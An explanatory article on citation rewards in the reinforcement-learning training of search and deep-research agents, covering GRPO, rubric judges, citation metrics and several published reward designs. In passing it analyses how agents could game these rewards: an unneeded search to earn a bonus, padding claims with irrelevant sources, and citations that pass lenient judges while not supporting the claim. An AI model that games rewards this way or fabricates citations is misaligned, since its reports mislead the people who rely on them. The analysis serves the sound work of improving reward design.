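# Citation rewards in the training of search and deep-research agents

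## How are search and deep-research agents trained, and what is a citation reward?

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results and search again before it answers a question. A deep-research agent does this for longer and ends by writing a report that cites sources for its claims. Both grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages once and the model writes its answer from them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), agents differ in that they decide for themselves when to search, what to search for and how to use the results. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a deep-research agent into four stages: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

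Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task several times, give each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A citation reward, which can be the whole reward or one part of it, depends on the sources the agent cites.

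Developers were training language models to cite before 2025, first with human ratings of the answers and later with automatic scores, as in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). Those earlier systems mostly worked from passages that a separate program had fetched, whereas agents find the sources themselves during the attempt.

### One question through the loop

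A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, made up of the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final text. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) includes a long example from DR Tulu-8B, an open deep-research agent whose four kinds of action are thinking, calling a tool, answering and citing. The model was asked how the narrow and broad approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility (CSR) differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address.

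The model first wrote a plan to look for definitions of the two terms, find out who each kind of report is for, and cross-check against known reporting standards. It then wrote a search query between two markers that set a tool call apart from ordinary text. When the model does this, the surrounding software stops it, runs the query, pastes the results into the text the model is working from, and lets it continue. Each result had a title, a web address, a sentence or two from the page, and an identifier. The first, with the identifier d7607bb2-0, came from a paper on mandatory CSR reporting. According to the one sentence shown, the choice between a narrow and a broad approach depends partly on views about the report's intended scope and audience.

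The model reviewed these results in its reasoning text, listed what was still missing, and searched again, this time for a standard on stakeholder engagement. It had planned at least four searches. After three, it noted that a paper defining both terms outright "would be ideal", but decided it had enough without one and wrote the answer.

The model cites sources in that answer by wrapping a piece of text in a tag that carries a snippet's identifier, so a reader or a program can go straight from the tag to the source sentence. Commercial systems typically give only a web address, as Shao and colleagues point out, so anyone checking the citation has to fetch the page and find the relevant passage.

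The tags show that the model cited its first source, d7607bb2-0, three times. The first citation, near the top of the answer, is for something the snippet contains. The other two are for "Choice of a narrow approach is linked to a narrower target audience" and "A broad approach targets a broader audience". The snippet supports neither claim, though both are plausible and the full paper may support them. A check that only confirmed that the identifier was valid, the page existed and the topic was right would pass all three citations.

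### Imitation first, then reward

An untrained model rarely keeps to such a loop. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example rollouts and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5, write most of the examples. They discarded rollouts that broke the expected format, as well as those that gave a wrong answer to a question with a short known answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, on the remaining 16,000 or so.

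Good examples of reasoning mixed with searching are hard to collect, according to *ReSearch* (2025), and a model trained to imitate them also learns its teacher's citing habits, good or bad. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not examples of good behaviour. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore skipped the imitation stage in *Search-R1* and trained the model to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference.

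Training a model to search requires one change to the usual method, because much of a rollout consists of search results that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues exclude these tokens from the training loss, so that the model learns only from its own queries, reasoning and answers. *ReSearch* and DR Tulu do the same.

Shao and colleagues report using 136 GPU hours for SFT, not counting GPT-5's work on the examples, and about 27,000 GPU hours over 70 days for reinforcement learning. The average score on four long-answer benchmarks rose from 31.9 for the base model with search tools to 53.9 after SFT and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. SFT brought the larger gain with far fewer GPU hours, though these averages cover much more than citations.

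### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The reinforcement learning method that recurs in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. It compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

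If four rollouts have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the tokens of the first two rollouts more likely and those of the last two less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing the model. This example uses the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts. Some software divides by one less, which gives advantages of ±0.87. Groups are larger in practice. Shao and colleagues used eight rollouts per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

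In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a report scores above its group's average, training reinforces all its sentences, including any with a bad citation. The method can distinguish good citations from bad ones only over many rollouts, and only if reports with good and bad citations tend to earn different rewards.

When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) links this weakness of GRPO to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. When a reward is the sum of several terms, a citation term on which all rollouts score alike likewise has no effect on training, however large its weight. For example, if all four rollouts above also receive a citation score of 0.7, the rewards become 1.7, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.7, the mean rises to 1.2, and the advantages are still +1,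 +1, −1 and −1.

This can happen partway through a run. *SAW* (2026) tracks a model that learned to call tools under two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct format. Early in training, the correctness reward levelled off and nearly stopped varying between rollouts, while the format reward kept varying. The experiment did not involve citations, but the same arithmetic applies to citation rewards.

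A related problem arises when a reward term varies, but only slightly. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing the advantage for each reward separately, then adding the advantages. In the invented group below, all four rollouts cite about equally well.

| Rollout | Answer reward | Citation reward | Advantage from the sum (GRPO) | Sum of separate advantages (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
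| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.09 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −2 |

GDPO then rescales the last column across the whole training batch. Under GRPO, the citations have almost no effect. Under GDPO, a difference of a tenth of a point in citation quality counts as much as getting the right answer, and rollouts 2 and 3 tie. The model learns from that difference whether it reflects better citations or only noise in the scoring.

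Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding, none of which involves citing. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies their method to a search agent. Rewards can still cancel under this method. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and the formula gives each rollout a total of zero when the two terms have equal weight. An agent therefore gets no training signal when its gains on citations exactly offset its losses on answers.

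### Rubrics and LLM judges

A program can check a short answer against a reference answer, but a report of several pages has no single correct text to compare it with. Developers therefore score the report against a rubric, a list of criteria that can be checked separately. A second language model, called an LLM judge, reads the report and returns a score for each criterion. In DR Tulu's training, the judge sees the question, the response and one criterion, and is instructed to assess only that criterion. It returns 0, 1 or 2, and the software halves this score.

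Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The rubric score is the weighted sum of the judge's scores divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the judge finds that a report fully meets a criterion of weight 2, half meets one of weight 1, and contains irrelevant program code, a fault of weight −1. The score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. Shao and colleagues saw this fault in a small trial run, when their model began to answer a request for a literature survey partly in Python.

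Rubrics are more useful for training when their criteria are specific. A response can satisfy "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention, but it has to name the benchmarks to satisfy "mentions benchmarks A and B." When Shao and colleagues had a model write rubrics from memory, 22% of the criteria stated a specific fact, compared with 56% when the model first received search results on the question. They also rewrite part of each rubric during training and drop any rewritten criterion on which all rollouts in the group score the same, because such a criterion doesn't affect the update, as the GRPO example shows.

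The choice of judge made a fairly small difference to DR Tulu's benchmark scores. Its average after 1,000 training steps was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, as both judge and rubric writer, and 59.6 with GPT models in those roles. Those benchmarks also rely on LLM judges, so the comparison would not reveal a blind spot that all such judges share.

A report can earn full marks on a rubric by stating every required fact without citing any source, so a rubric score alone is not a citation reward. Shao and colleagues therefore add a separate citation term, for which a judge compares the report's claims with the snippets cited for them.

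### How citations fail, and how benchmarks count them

A report on shift work might state that night-shift nurses sleep 80 minutes less per day than their day-shift colleagues. The citation for this claim can fail in three ways.

- A **fabricated** citation points to a page or work that never existed. The report cites "Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019", complete with a journal and a page range, and nobody ever wrote such a paper.
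- A **misattributed** citation credits a real finding or work to the wrong author or source. A hospital in Oslo measured the 80 minutes, and the report credits the World Health Organization.
- An **unsupported** citation points to a real source that does not back the claim. The cited paper exists and is about nurses, but its authors asked only how tired they felt and never measured sleep.

A lookup can expose the invented paper, but a person or model has to read the source to catch the third case. The second case is the easiest to misclassify, because a checker who doesn't find the 80-minute figure on the World Health Organization's page may record the citation as unsupported and never learn that the figure was real.

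Benchmarks usually measure support with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of its claims that the cited sources support. A report needs both to be high because, as *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) points out, a response that cited every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall but very low precision.

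Suppose a report makes five claims and has five citations. Claim A has two citations that each fully support it, and claim B has one that does. Claim C has one citation that supports half of it, claim D has one that is irrelevant, and claim E has none. Two of the five claims are fully supported, so recall is 40%.

Precision depends on the rule for partial support, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same rule. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions that *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes, counts citations that support a claim fully or partially. Four of the five citations do, which gives 80%. Its final figure is an average over the four claims with citations, so A's two good citations count once and the result is 75%. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* counts a partial citation only when the claim's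 citations together support it completely. This excludes C's citation and lowers precision to 60%.

The judge's instructions also matter. *AstaBench* (2025), the suite that includes ScholarQA-CS2, prints its judge's prompt. The judge must use quotes from the sources to sort each claim's citations into supporting and non-supporting. If a reference has a title but no quote, the judge should count it as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is likely relevant. Under that rule, the nurses paper that never measured sleep would count as supporting if the agent supplied only its title.

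## What are these agents usually rewarded for?

Several published rewards for search agents depend on whether the short answer is right, whether the agent came across the right answer while searching, or how highly an LLM judge rates the finished report. These rewards do not score citations.

### Matching the reference answer

Jin and colleagues gave Search-R1 the simplest reward of this type:

$$r = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

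Exact match (EM) gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. If the reference is "Marie Curie", an agent that answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie" gets 0.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, use a softer measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision, P) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (recall, R):

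$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the longer name, P is 2/3 and R is 1, which gives 0.8. Zhong and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 if the agent ran a search and its answer has any overlap with the reference, so this answer would earn 0.9 if the agent had searched. The bonus doesn't depend on what the search returned, so an agent that already knows the answer can run one unnecessary search and earn the full 1.1.

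Neither reward depends on where the answer came from, so an agent that read the answer on a good page gets the same reward as one that remembered or guessed it.

Agents trained this way also get no practice at writing reports. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) tested Search-R1-7B on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that call for long reports. Search-R1-7B scored 9.7 for report quality, while Qwen3-8B, which had search tools but no such training, scored 34.4. The two started from different base models, so the reward probably explains only part of the gap.

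### Credit for finding the evidence

Answer matching gives a reward of zero to an agent that searched well but misread what it found. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the group provides no training signal. Some developers therefore give partial credit for evidence.

In SIGHT, the agent has to write a short note after every search result, setting down what in the result bears on the question. Zhong and colleagues call these notes self-evidence. For a rollout in the correct format, the reward is:

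$$R = \begin{cases} F_1 + 0.1 & \text{if the answer overlaps with the reference and the agent searched} \\ F_1 & \text{if the answer overlaps with the reference and the agent did not search} \\ 0.2 & \text{if there is no overlap, but the notes contain the reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rollout that breaks the format gets −0.5 or −1 instead.

Suppose the question asks where an architect was born, and the reference answer is Turin. The agent notes that she "was born in Turin and trained in Milan", then answers "Milan". It earns an evidence credit of 0.2. If the other three rollouts in a group of four earn nothing, the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.087, and this rollout's advantage is +1.73. A reward of 1 would have given it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the spread within the group. So when all the answers in a group are wrong, even a small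 evidence credit can affect training as much as a full reward would.

The evidence credit improved the answers modestly. Zhong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven question sets. On average it gave an exactly matching answer 37.30% of the time, compared with 36.45% without the credit. Removing the notes as well as the credit gave 36.89%, so writing notes without being rewarded for them was slightly worse than writing none. None of these figures measures citations, since the agent gives only a short answer.

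SIGHT uses the reference answer in a second way, outside the reward. After each search result, the software measures how much more probable the model now finds the correct answer:

$$\text{Score} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{history, result}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{history})$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer. If a result doubles the probability of $y^*$, the score is about 0.69. When the score is above 0.5, the software starts an extra rollout from that point, with a hint that critical information has been found. When the score is below 0, it inserts a hint to work out what is missing and search for it. Useful evidence therefore affects both how rollouts score and which ones the model learns from.

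Credit of this kind is for the search, but the agent chooses its citations while writing. In the previous section's example of a report on night-shift nurses, the agent could find the Oslo hospital's page, record the 80 minutes in its notes, and then cite the World Health Organization for that figure. It could still earn the credit if the credit depends only on the notes.

The test is also an unreliable check on whether the model found the right page. The program looks for the reference answer in the notes the model writes, not in the retrieved page, so a model can pass by writing the right name from memory. It can also find the right page and fail because it noted "an hour and twenty minutes" when the reference is "80 minutes". And since the credit applies only when the answer has earned nothing, a correct answer is rewarded even without evidence.

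Rewarding retrieval may still help with sourcing indirectly, because an agent can't properly cite a page that it never found.

### A judge's rating of the report

Matching doesn't work for long reports, so their developers turn to LLM judges. In *O-Researcher* (2026), the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO describes a model trained with GRPO on this reward:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{quality}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

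For the quality term, a judge reads the question and the report and scores the report's comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The term is the average of the four scores. The judge does not receive the sources, so it could detect that a report has citations but could not compare them with the cited pages.

The tool term depends on N, the number of searches or the number of pages opened, whichever is smaller. The term is 0 when N is below 2, (N − 2)/6 when N is from 2 to 8, and −1 when N is above 8. An agent that runs ten searches and opens five pages has N = 5 and a tool score of 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the weighted sum. An agent that runs twenty searches and opens no pages gets 0. The term encourages the agent to open pages, whether or not it uses them in the report.

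The format term checks that every opening tag has a closing tag and that the output contains the tag for the final answer, but it does not check citations. The prompt template for the model's training examples requires a list of references and a citation for every key fact, so the model learns to cite by imitation. No term in the later reward specifically checks that the model keeps citing or that its citations are accurate.

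The four qualities in the reward are also the four that DeepResearch Bench uses to score report quality. The benchmark has a separate part for citations, which has no counterpart in the reward. Citation accuracy is the benchmark's name for citation precision, and effective citations are, roughly, the number of supporting citations per report. OPPO's team published these scores in January 2026, alongside those of other systems:

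| Model | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the base model | 33.38 | 44.27 | 8.96 |
| O-Researcher after SFT | 46.24 | 29.13 | 22.63 |
| O-Researcher after reinforcement learning | 48.48 | 31.99 | 26.01 |
| MiroThinker | 41.79 | 26.32 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 45.66 | none | none |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.24 | 31.26 |
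| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44 | 111.21 |

Most of the change in O-Researcher's citations happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives roughly 20 total citations per report for the base model and 78 after SFT. On that estimate, the model added about 14 accurate citations per report and 44 inaccurate ones.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by less than three points, leaving it still well below the base model's. *O-Researcher* credits this gain to a reward designed for "factual grounding", but the reward formula has no term that compares claims with sources. The model also opened more pages as training went on, which may have contributed to the gain.

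On DeepResearchGym, O-Researcher had the highest citation precision in the comparison, at 51.45, while Perplexity Deep Research got 30.56. But Perplexity was far ahead on DeepResearch Bench, so citation scores from different benchmarks evidently don't measure quite the same thing.

### Rubrics that may or may not mention citations

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, scores reports against rubrics written for each task. According to its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a strong language model first writes the criteria and their weights, then writes a user's question to fit the criteria. A smaller judge model, trained to imitate a stronger model's scores, scores each report.

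StepFun's scoring is stricter than DR Tulu's. StepFun found that its judges often disagreed with one another, and with human experts, about which criteria a report had partially met. It therefore gives no credit for partly meeting a desirable criterion and the full penalty for partly showing a fault. In the earlier rubric example, DR Tulu's method gave a report 0.5. Under StepFun's rule, the half-met criterion earns nothing, so the same formula gives (2 + 0 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

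StepFun also uses a different training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). At each token, a second model, called the critic, estimates the rollout's final score. With StepFun's settings, a token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's estimate at that point. Tokens in the same report can therefore have different advantages, unlike in basic GRPO. But a bad citation is still penalized only if it lowers the final score.

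Whether the reward covers citations depends on the rubrics, and StepFun's report doesn't include the ones used in training, so some may have a criterion about citations. The model learned its citation format earlier, during SFT. The report's conclusion lists "traceable citations" among the training objectives StepFun wants to add, which suggests that they played at most a small part in training this model. The judge learned its task from examples that each contained a question, a rubric and a report. If it is given only the same material when it scores the agent, it can tell whether a claim has a citation but not whether the cited page supports the claim.

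The same caution applies to one of StepFun's results. Step-DeepResearch tied with Gemini for the top citation quality score, 57.0, on the ResearchRubrics benchmark, and StepFun concludes that verifiable sources fully substantiate the model's findings. But StepFun instructed the benchmark's judge to rely only on what is in the document, so a report with well-placed citations to the wrong pages could do well.

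### Rewarding the plan and the use of notes

Hussain and colleagues publish every weight in their reward, so readers can trace what happens to the citations. Their DecomposeR-8B first draws up a research plan as a graph. Some points are searches, others combine the findings of several searches into a short report on one part of the question, and the last is the final answer. The developers train planning and writing one after the other.

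The planning reward is 0.4 for covering the rubric, 0.3 for the quality of the searches and 0.3 for the structure of the graph. A plan that is not a valid graph gets zero. The program calculates the reward before the agent writes anything, so citations can't affect it.

For the writing stage, the reward is:

$$R_{\text{ans}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{synth}}$$

The first half of the reward is for the short reports. The plan lists the key points that each report has to cover, and the program measures coverage by similarity of meaning, using numerical representations of the sentences, and by the share of each key point's words that appear in the text. The second half is for the final answer. An LLM judge scores the answer against a rubric, and the program measures how many words from the short reports reappear in it. This last measure discourages the model from ignoring its own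 research. When Hussain and colleagues removed it, the overlap between the short reports and the final answer fell from 0.82 to 0.61, although the benchmark scores dropped by only about a point.

The model writes citations because the prompt requires an evidence identifier after each factual claim, but the program deletes these identifiers before it counts words. For example, if a short report states that tree roots absorb nitrate and cites snippet N1-R4, the word count is the same whether the final answer repeats that sentence with the right identifier, the wrong one, or none.

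The judge is instructed to give zero to a point that is "absent, wrong, or unsupported", and some rubrics may include a criterion for evidence quality. But the judge gets only the question, the answer and the rubric, so it can tell only whether a claim looks supported. Hussain and colleagues list the lack of a separate check on faithfulness to sources as a limitation of the system. They also ran the citation part of DeepResearch Bench, but their main table gives only the report-quality score.

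### Which agents cite at all

In late 2025, Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with earlier open agents and found that the trained ones produced no citations. By 2026, open agents such as O-Researcher and DecomposeR-8B did cite. Their developers had trained both on example reports with citations before reinforcement learning.

Other open agents cited little or nothing in OPPO's comparison. Tongyi DeepResearch, from Alibaba, gave no reference links, so the team could not calculate citation scores for it. MiroThinker averaged 0.22 effective citations per report, or about one in every five reports. General-purpose models also did poorly. The open-weight Kimi-K2-Thinking averaged 0.97 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.10, while OpenAI's research agent based on o3 averaged 40.79.

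These figures come from a team ranking its own model, and they may depend on how the team prompted the others. An agent that leaves out links by default might include them when asked. Still, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 45.66 for report quality, above Perplexity's 42.25, so an agent can do well on that half of the benchmark without citing anything.

The rewards used to train commercial agents are harder to determine. StepFun's survey covers the models, planning and search methods of OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's products. It says that Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher end to end by reinforcement learning and that Alibaba also used reinforcement learning for Tongyi DeepResearch, but it gives no reward terms for any of the five companies' agents. Perplexity's 90% citation accuracy could come from a citation reward, from training examples, or from software that attaches the links after the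 model writes its text.

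## How does a reward score the citations in a long report?

A long report can make dozens of claims, each with its own sources, and a citation reward has to score them all with one number. Shao and colleagues give the formulas they use to do this for DR Tulu, and the rewards for two later agents, DeepRubric-8B and Dr.Credit, follow the same basic steps. A program splits the finished report into claims and checks that the cited sources exist. An LLM judge then decides whether those sources support the claims.

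### Checking that the sources exist

The software stores the passages that DR Tulu's tools return and indexes them by identifier. When the agent finishes its report, a program extracts a list of claims and the identifiers that each claim cites. A claim can cite several passages or none.

*DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this procedure for its own agent and describes the extraction in more detail. The program treats the text inside a citation tag as one cited claim and text outside the tags as uncited claims.

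The program then computes the share of valid identifiers:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = \frac{\text{distinct cited identifiers that are in the store}}{\text{distinct cited identifiers}}$$

A report without citations gets 0. An identifier that appears ten times in the report counts once.

This step needs no judge. A fabricated citation in DR Tulu's format is an identifier that no tool returned, so the lookup catches every one. The lookup would miss an invented paper that the agent names in a sentence without a tag, and it passes any real passage, even one unrelated to the claim.

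### Scoring each claim

If a claim has citations, the software joins the cited passages into one text, and the judge rates how well this text supports the claim. The support score r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues give their judge fairly lenient instructions. A claim has full support if the passages back most of its information, and partial support if they back more than half, though a small portion may be missing from the passages or even contradict them. A claim that names the wrong source could therefore earn partial credit. For example, if a report credits the World Health Organization with the finding that night-shift nurses sleep 80 minutes less, but cites the Oslo hospital's page, everything in the claim matches the page except the name.

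If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The support score is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Under DeepRubric's instructions, numbers, comparisons, empirical results and attributions need a source. Transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations do not, so each scores 1, the same as a perfectly sourced fact.

The judge also gives each claim a relevance score p. It is 1 if the joined passages contain some key information from the claim and 0 if they are almost unrelated to it. A claim without citations gets 1, since it has no irrelevant source. The program combines the two scores into an F1 score for the claim:

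$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}$$

When both scores are 0, f(c) is 0 too.

The relevance score can change very little in this formula. If the passages don't support the claim, r is 0, so F1 is 0 whatever p is. If they support more than half of the claim, they must also be relevant to it, unless the judge's scores are inconsistent. F1 is therefore 1 for full support and 0 for no support, and the formula's main effect is to raise the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.667.

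The program averages F1 over all the claims and adds the share of valid identifiers:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

### A four-claim report

Suppose an agent writes a very short report on shift work, with four claims and three citations.

| Claim | What it cites | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Night-shift nurses at an Oslo hospital sleep 80 minutes less per day | A retrieved passage that gives this figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
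| B. Night nurses are more tired and leave their jobs twice as often | A retrieved passage that confirms both effects but not "twice" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| C. One European nurse in five works nights | Nothing, though the claim needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D. Short naps cut errors by a third | An identifier that no tool returned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table's scores for claim D are based on the assumption that the judge receives an empty text, which supports no claim, when an identifier matches nothing. The published formula doesn't specify what the judge receives in this case.

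The average F1 is (1 + 0.667 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.417. The share of valid identifiers is 2/3, or 0.667. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.667, or about 0.52.

If the agent had left claim D uncited, the claim would still score 0 because it needs a source. But both remaining identifiers would be valid, so the reward would rise to 0.65. An invented source therefore lowers the reward more than a missing one does, entirely because of the lookup.

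The DR Tulu answer on corporate social responsibility, described earlier, cites one snippet for three claims, but the snippet supports only one of them. A strict judge would score the claims 1, 0 and 0. If the answer contained nothing else, the average F1 would be 0.333, the only identifier would be valid, and the reward would be 0.6. The two unsupported claims would score 0 even if the full paper supports them, because the judge compares each claim with the retrieved passage.

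### What "recall" and "precision" mean in the formula

Shao and colleagues call the support score "recall" and the relevance score "precision", and Zhu, Wei and colleagues use the same names. In benchmarks, by contrast, recall is a share of claims and precision is a share of citations.

*Wyvern* (2026), which describes an agent that writes reports with text and images, gives a standard version of the benchmark formulas. A model decides whether a text supports a claim, yes or no, with no partial credit. For precision, a citation counts only if the claim's sources together support it and the citation also passes this test:

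$$f(c, s) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad f(c, R \setminus \{s\}) = 0$$

Here f is 1 when the text supports claim c and 0 when it doesn't, s is the cited source, and R is the full set of sources cited for the claim. A source counts if it supports the claim on its own, or if the claim loses its support when the source is removed from R.

By these formulas, the four-claim report has a recall of 25%, because only claim A is fully supported, and a precision of 33%, because one in three citations counts.

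An agent that attaches too many sources to a claim can earn a higher reward while its precision on a benchmark gets worse. Suppose it adds two irrelevant passages, both retrieved, to claim A. Neither passes the benchmark test, so benchmark precision falls from 33% to 20%. DR Tulu's judge reads the claim's three passages as one text, finds the Oslo figure in it, and still gives claim A full marks, so the reward's precision score for that claim stays at 1. The overall reward rises to 0.57 because four of the five identifiers are now valid.

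*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, scores the same two things differently. Its support term also checks whether the sources together support the claim, but it takes the harmonic mean, as F1 does, of that result and the share of sources that support the claim individually. With the two irrelevant passages added, claim A has a joint support of 1 and an individual share of 1/3, so the padding halves its score from 1 to 0.5.

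This version may be too strict with claims that draw on two sources. For example, a report might claim that the sleep gap is wider in Oslo than in Bergen and cite one passage for each city. The benchmark test accepts both passages, because the claim loses its support if either is removed. In Dr.Credit's formula, the individual share could be 0 because neither passage supports the whole comparison, and the claim's score would then be 0 too. The score depends largely on how the judge rates a passage that supports half of a claim. Claims that need two sources are likely to come up, because the prompt tells the agent that it may cite several sources for joint support.

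The prompt also allows the agent to cite only pages it has opened, not the snippets in search results. Another model extracts up to 2,048 tokens of evidence from the opened pages. An agent that follows the prompt can't base a claim on a one-sentence preview the way DR Tulu did in the answer on corporate social responsibility.

### Paying for the form of a citation

DR Tulu has a separate format reward, which pays for the outward shape of the output:

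$$r_{\text{fmt}} = 0.5\,a + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,q$$

Here a is 1 if the output has a final answer between the right tags, c is 1 if it has at least one citation tag, and q is 1 if it has at least one valid search query. One citation tag earns the full 0.3, whatever it points to, and additional citations earn nothing more.

Another reward is the number of non-empty search queries divided by three, capped at 1. In the DR Tulu rollout described earlier, the agent planned at least four searches but stopped after three, the number at which this reward reaches its maximum. That may be a coincidence, since the scientific questions in DR Tulu's training examples averaged 3.5 tool calls.

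Shao and colleagues describe the format reward as an easily computed signal that steers the model towards well-formed output. It probably matters only early in training. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals, the format and tool rewards both levelled off within the first 100 steps. Once every rollout in a GRPO group has a citation tag, the format reward no longer affects training.

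DeepRubric's citation reward goes further into form. It keeps DR Tulu's split of 0.6 for the average F1 and 0.4 for structure, but replaces the simple share of valid identifiers with this:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v \cdot m \cdot (0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n)$$

- v is the share of valid identifiers, as in DR Tulu.
- m is the share of cited claims with at least 4 words or similar units and at least 18 characters, which rules out tags around a single word.
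- d measures how well the citations are spread over the report. It combines the range they cover, how even the gaps are, and how close their average position is to the middle.
- n is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, with a maximum of 1.

For the four-claim report, v is 2/3 and n is 2/6. If all three cited claims are long enough and the two valid citations are ideally spread, m and d are both 1. The structural part is then 0.667 × (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.067), or 0.578, and the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.578, or about 0.48. This is slightly below DR Tulu's 0.52 because the report has only two valid sources.

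A target of six sources is the same for every question, but a report on a narrow legal point may need two sources and a literature survey sixty. The term also doesn't measure whether the sources support the report's claims, so it can reward adding bad sources as well as good ones.

### Comparing the citations with a reference

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Report*, score citations without asking a judge about each one. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes a report one section at a time and decides after each draft whether any section needs to be divided further. They trained it first with supervised fine-tuning, then with rewards for single actions, such as one search or one written passage, and finally with rewards for whole reports.

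The citation reward belongs to the middle stage. Li and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, do the same work and used its rollouts as a reference for each action. When the agent writes a passage, the program computes an F1 score from the overlap between the sources the agent cites and those in the reference. If the agent cites even one hallucinated source, the score is 0.

Suppose the reference passage cites four papers, P1 to P4, and the agent cites P1, P2 and P5. Two of the agent's three citations are in the reference, and it found two of the reference's four papers, so F1 is 0.571. If the agent also cites a made-up paper, F1 drops to 0. Li and colleagues call this score citation precision, although it is not the same measure as the benchmark's precision or DR Tulu's.

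This kind of comparison takes little compute and avoids a judge's errors, but it rewards the agent for choosing the same sources as the larger model. P5 may be the best source for its claim and still lower the score. If the larger model cited a paper carelessly, the agent is rewarded for citing it too. Like supervised fine-tuning, this reward passes on a teacher's citing habits.

Overlap doesn't show whether a source supports the sentence next to it, so Li and colleagues add a faithfulness check, which penalizes factual claims that don't agree with their citations. A check on basic properties tests whether each passage has between 0 and 12 citations. An LLM judge also scores relevance, coverage, depth and novelty. The paper doesn't give the weights of these parts of the reward.

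The program rewards one passage at a time, so it can connect a bad citation with the passage that contains it. Under DR Tulu's reward, a bad citation slightly lowers the score of the whole report, and basic GRPO spreads that effect over every token the agent wrote.

Dr.Credit gives finer feedback on the searching but not on the citing. Its judge assesses what each opened page adds to the evidence for each rubric criterion. A page that gives strong new support for one criterion and partial support for another gets 0.5 + 0.2, and a later page with the same information gets nothing. Searches that led to a useful page share in its credit. Dr.Credit converts these credits into advantages and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the corresponding step. The last step, in which the agent writes the report and chooses its citations, gets only the ordinary advantage for the whole rollout.

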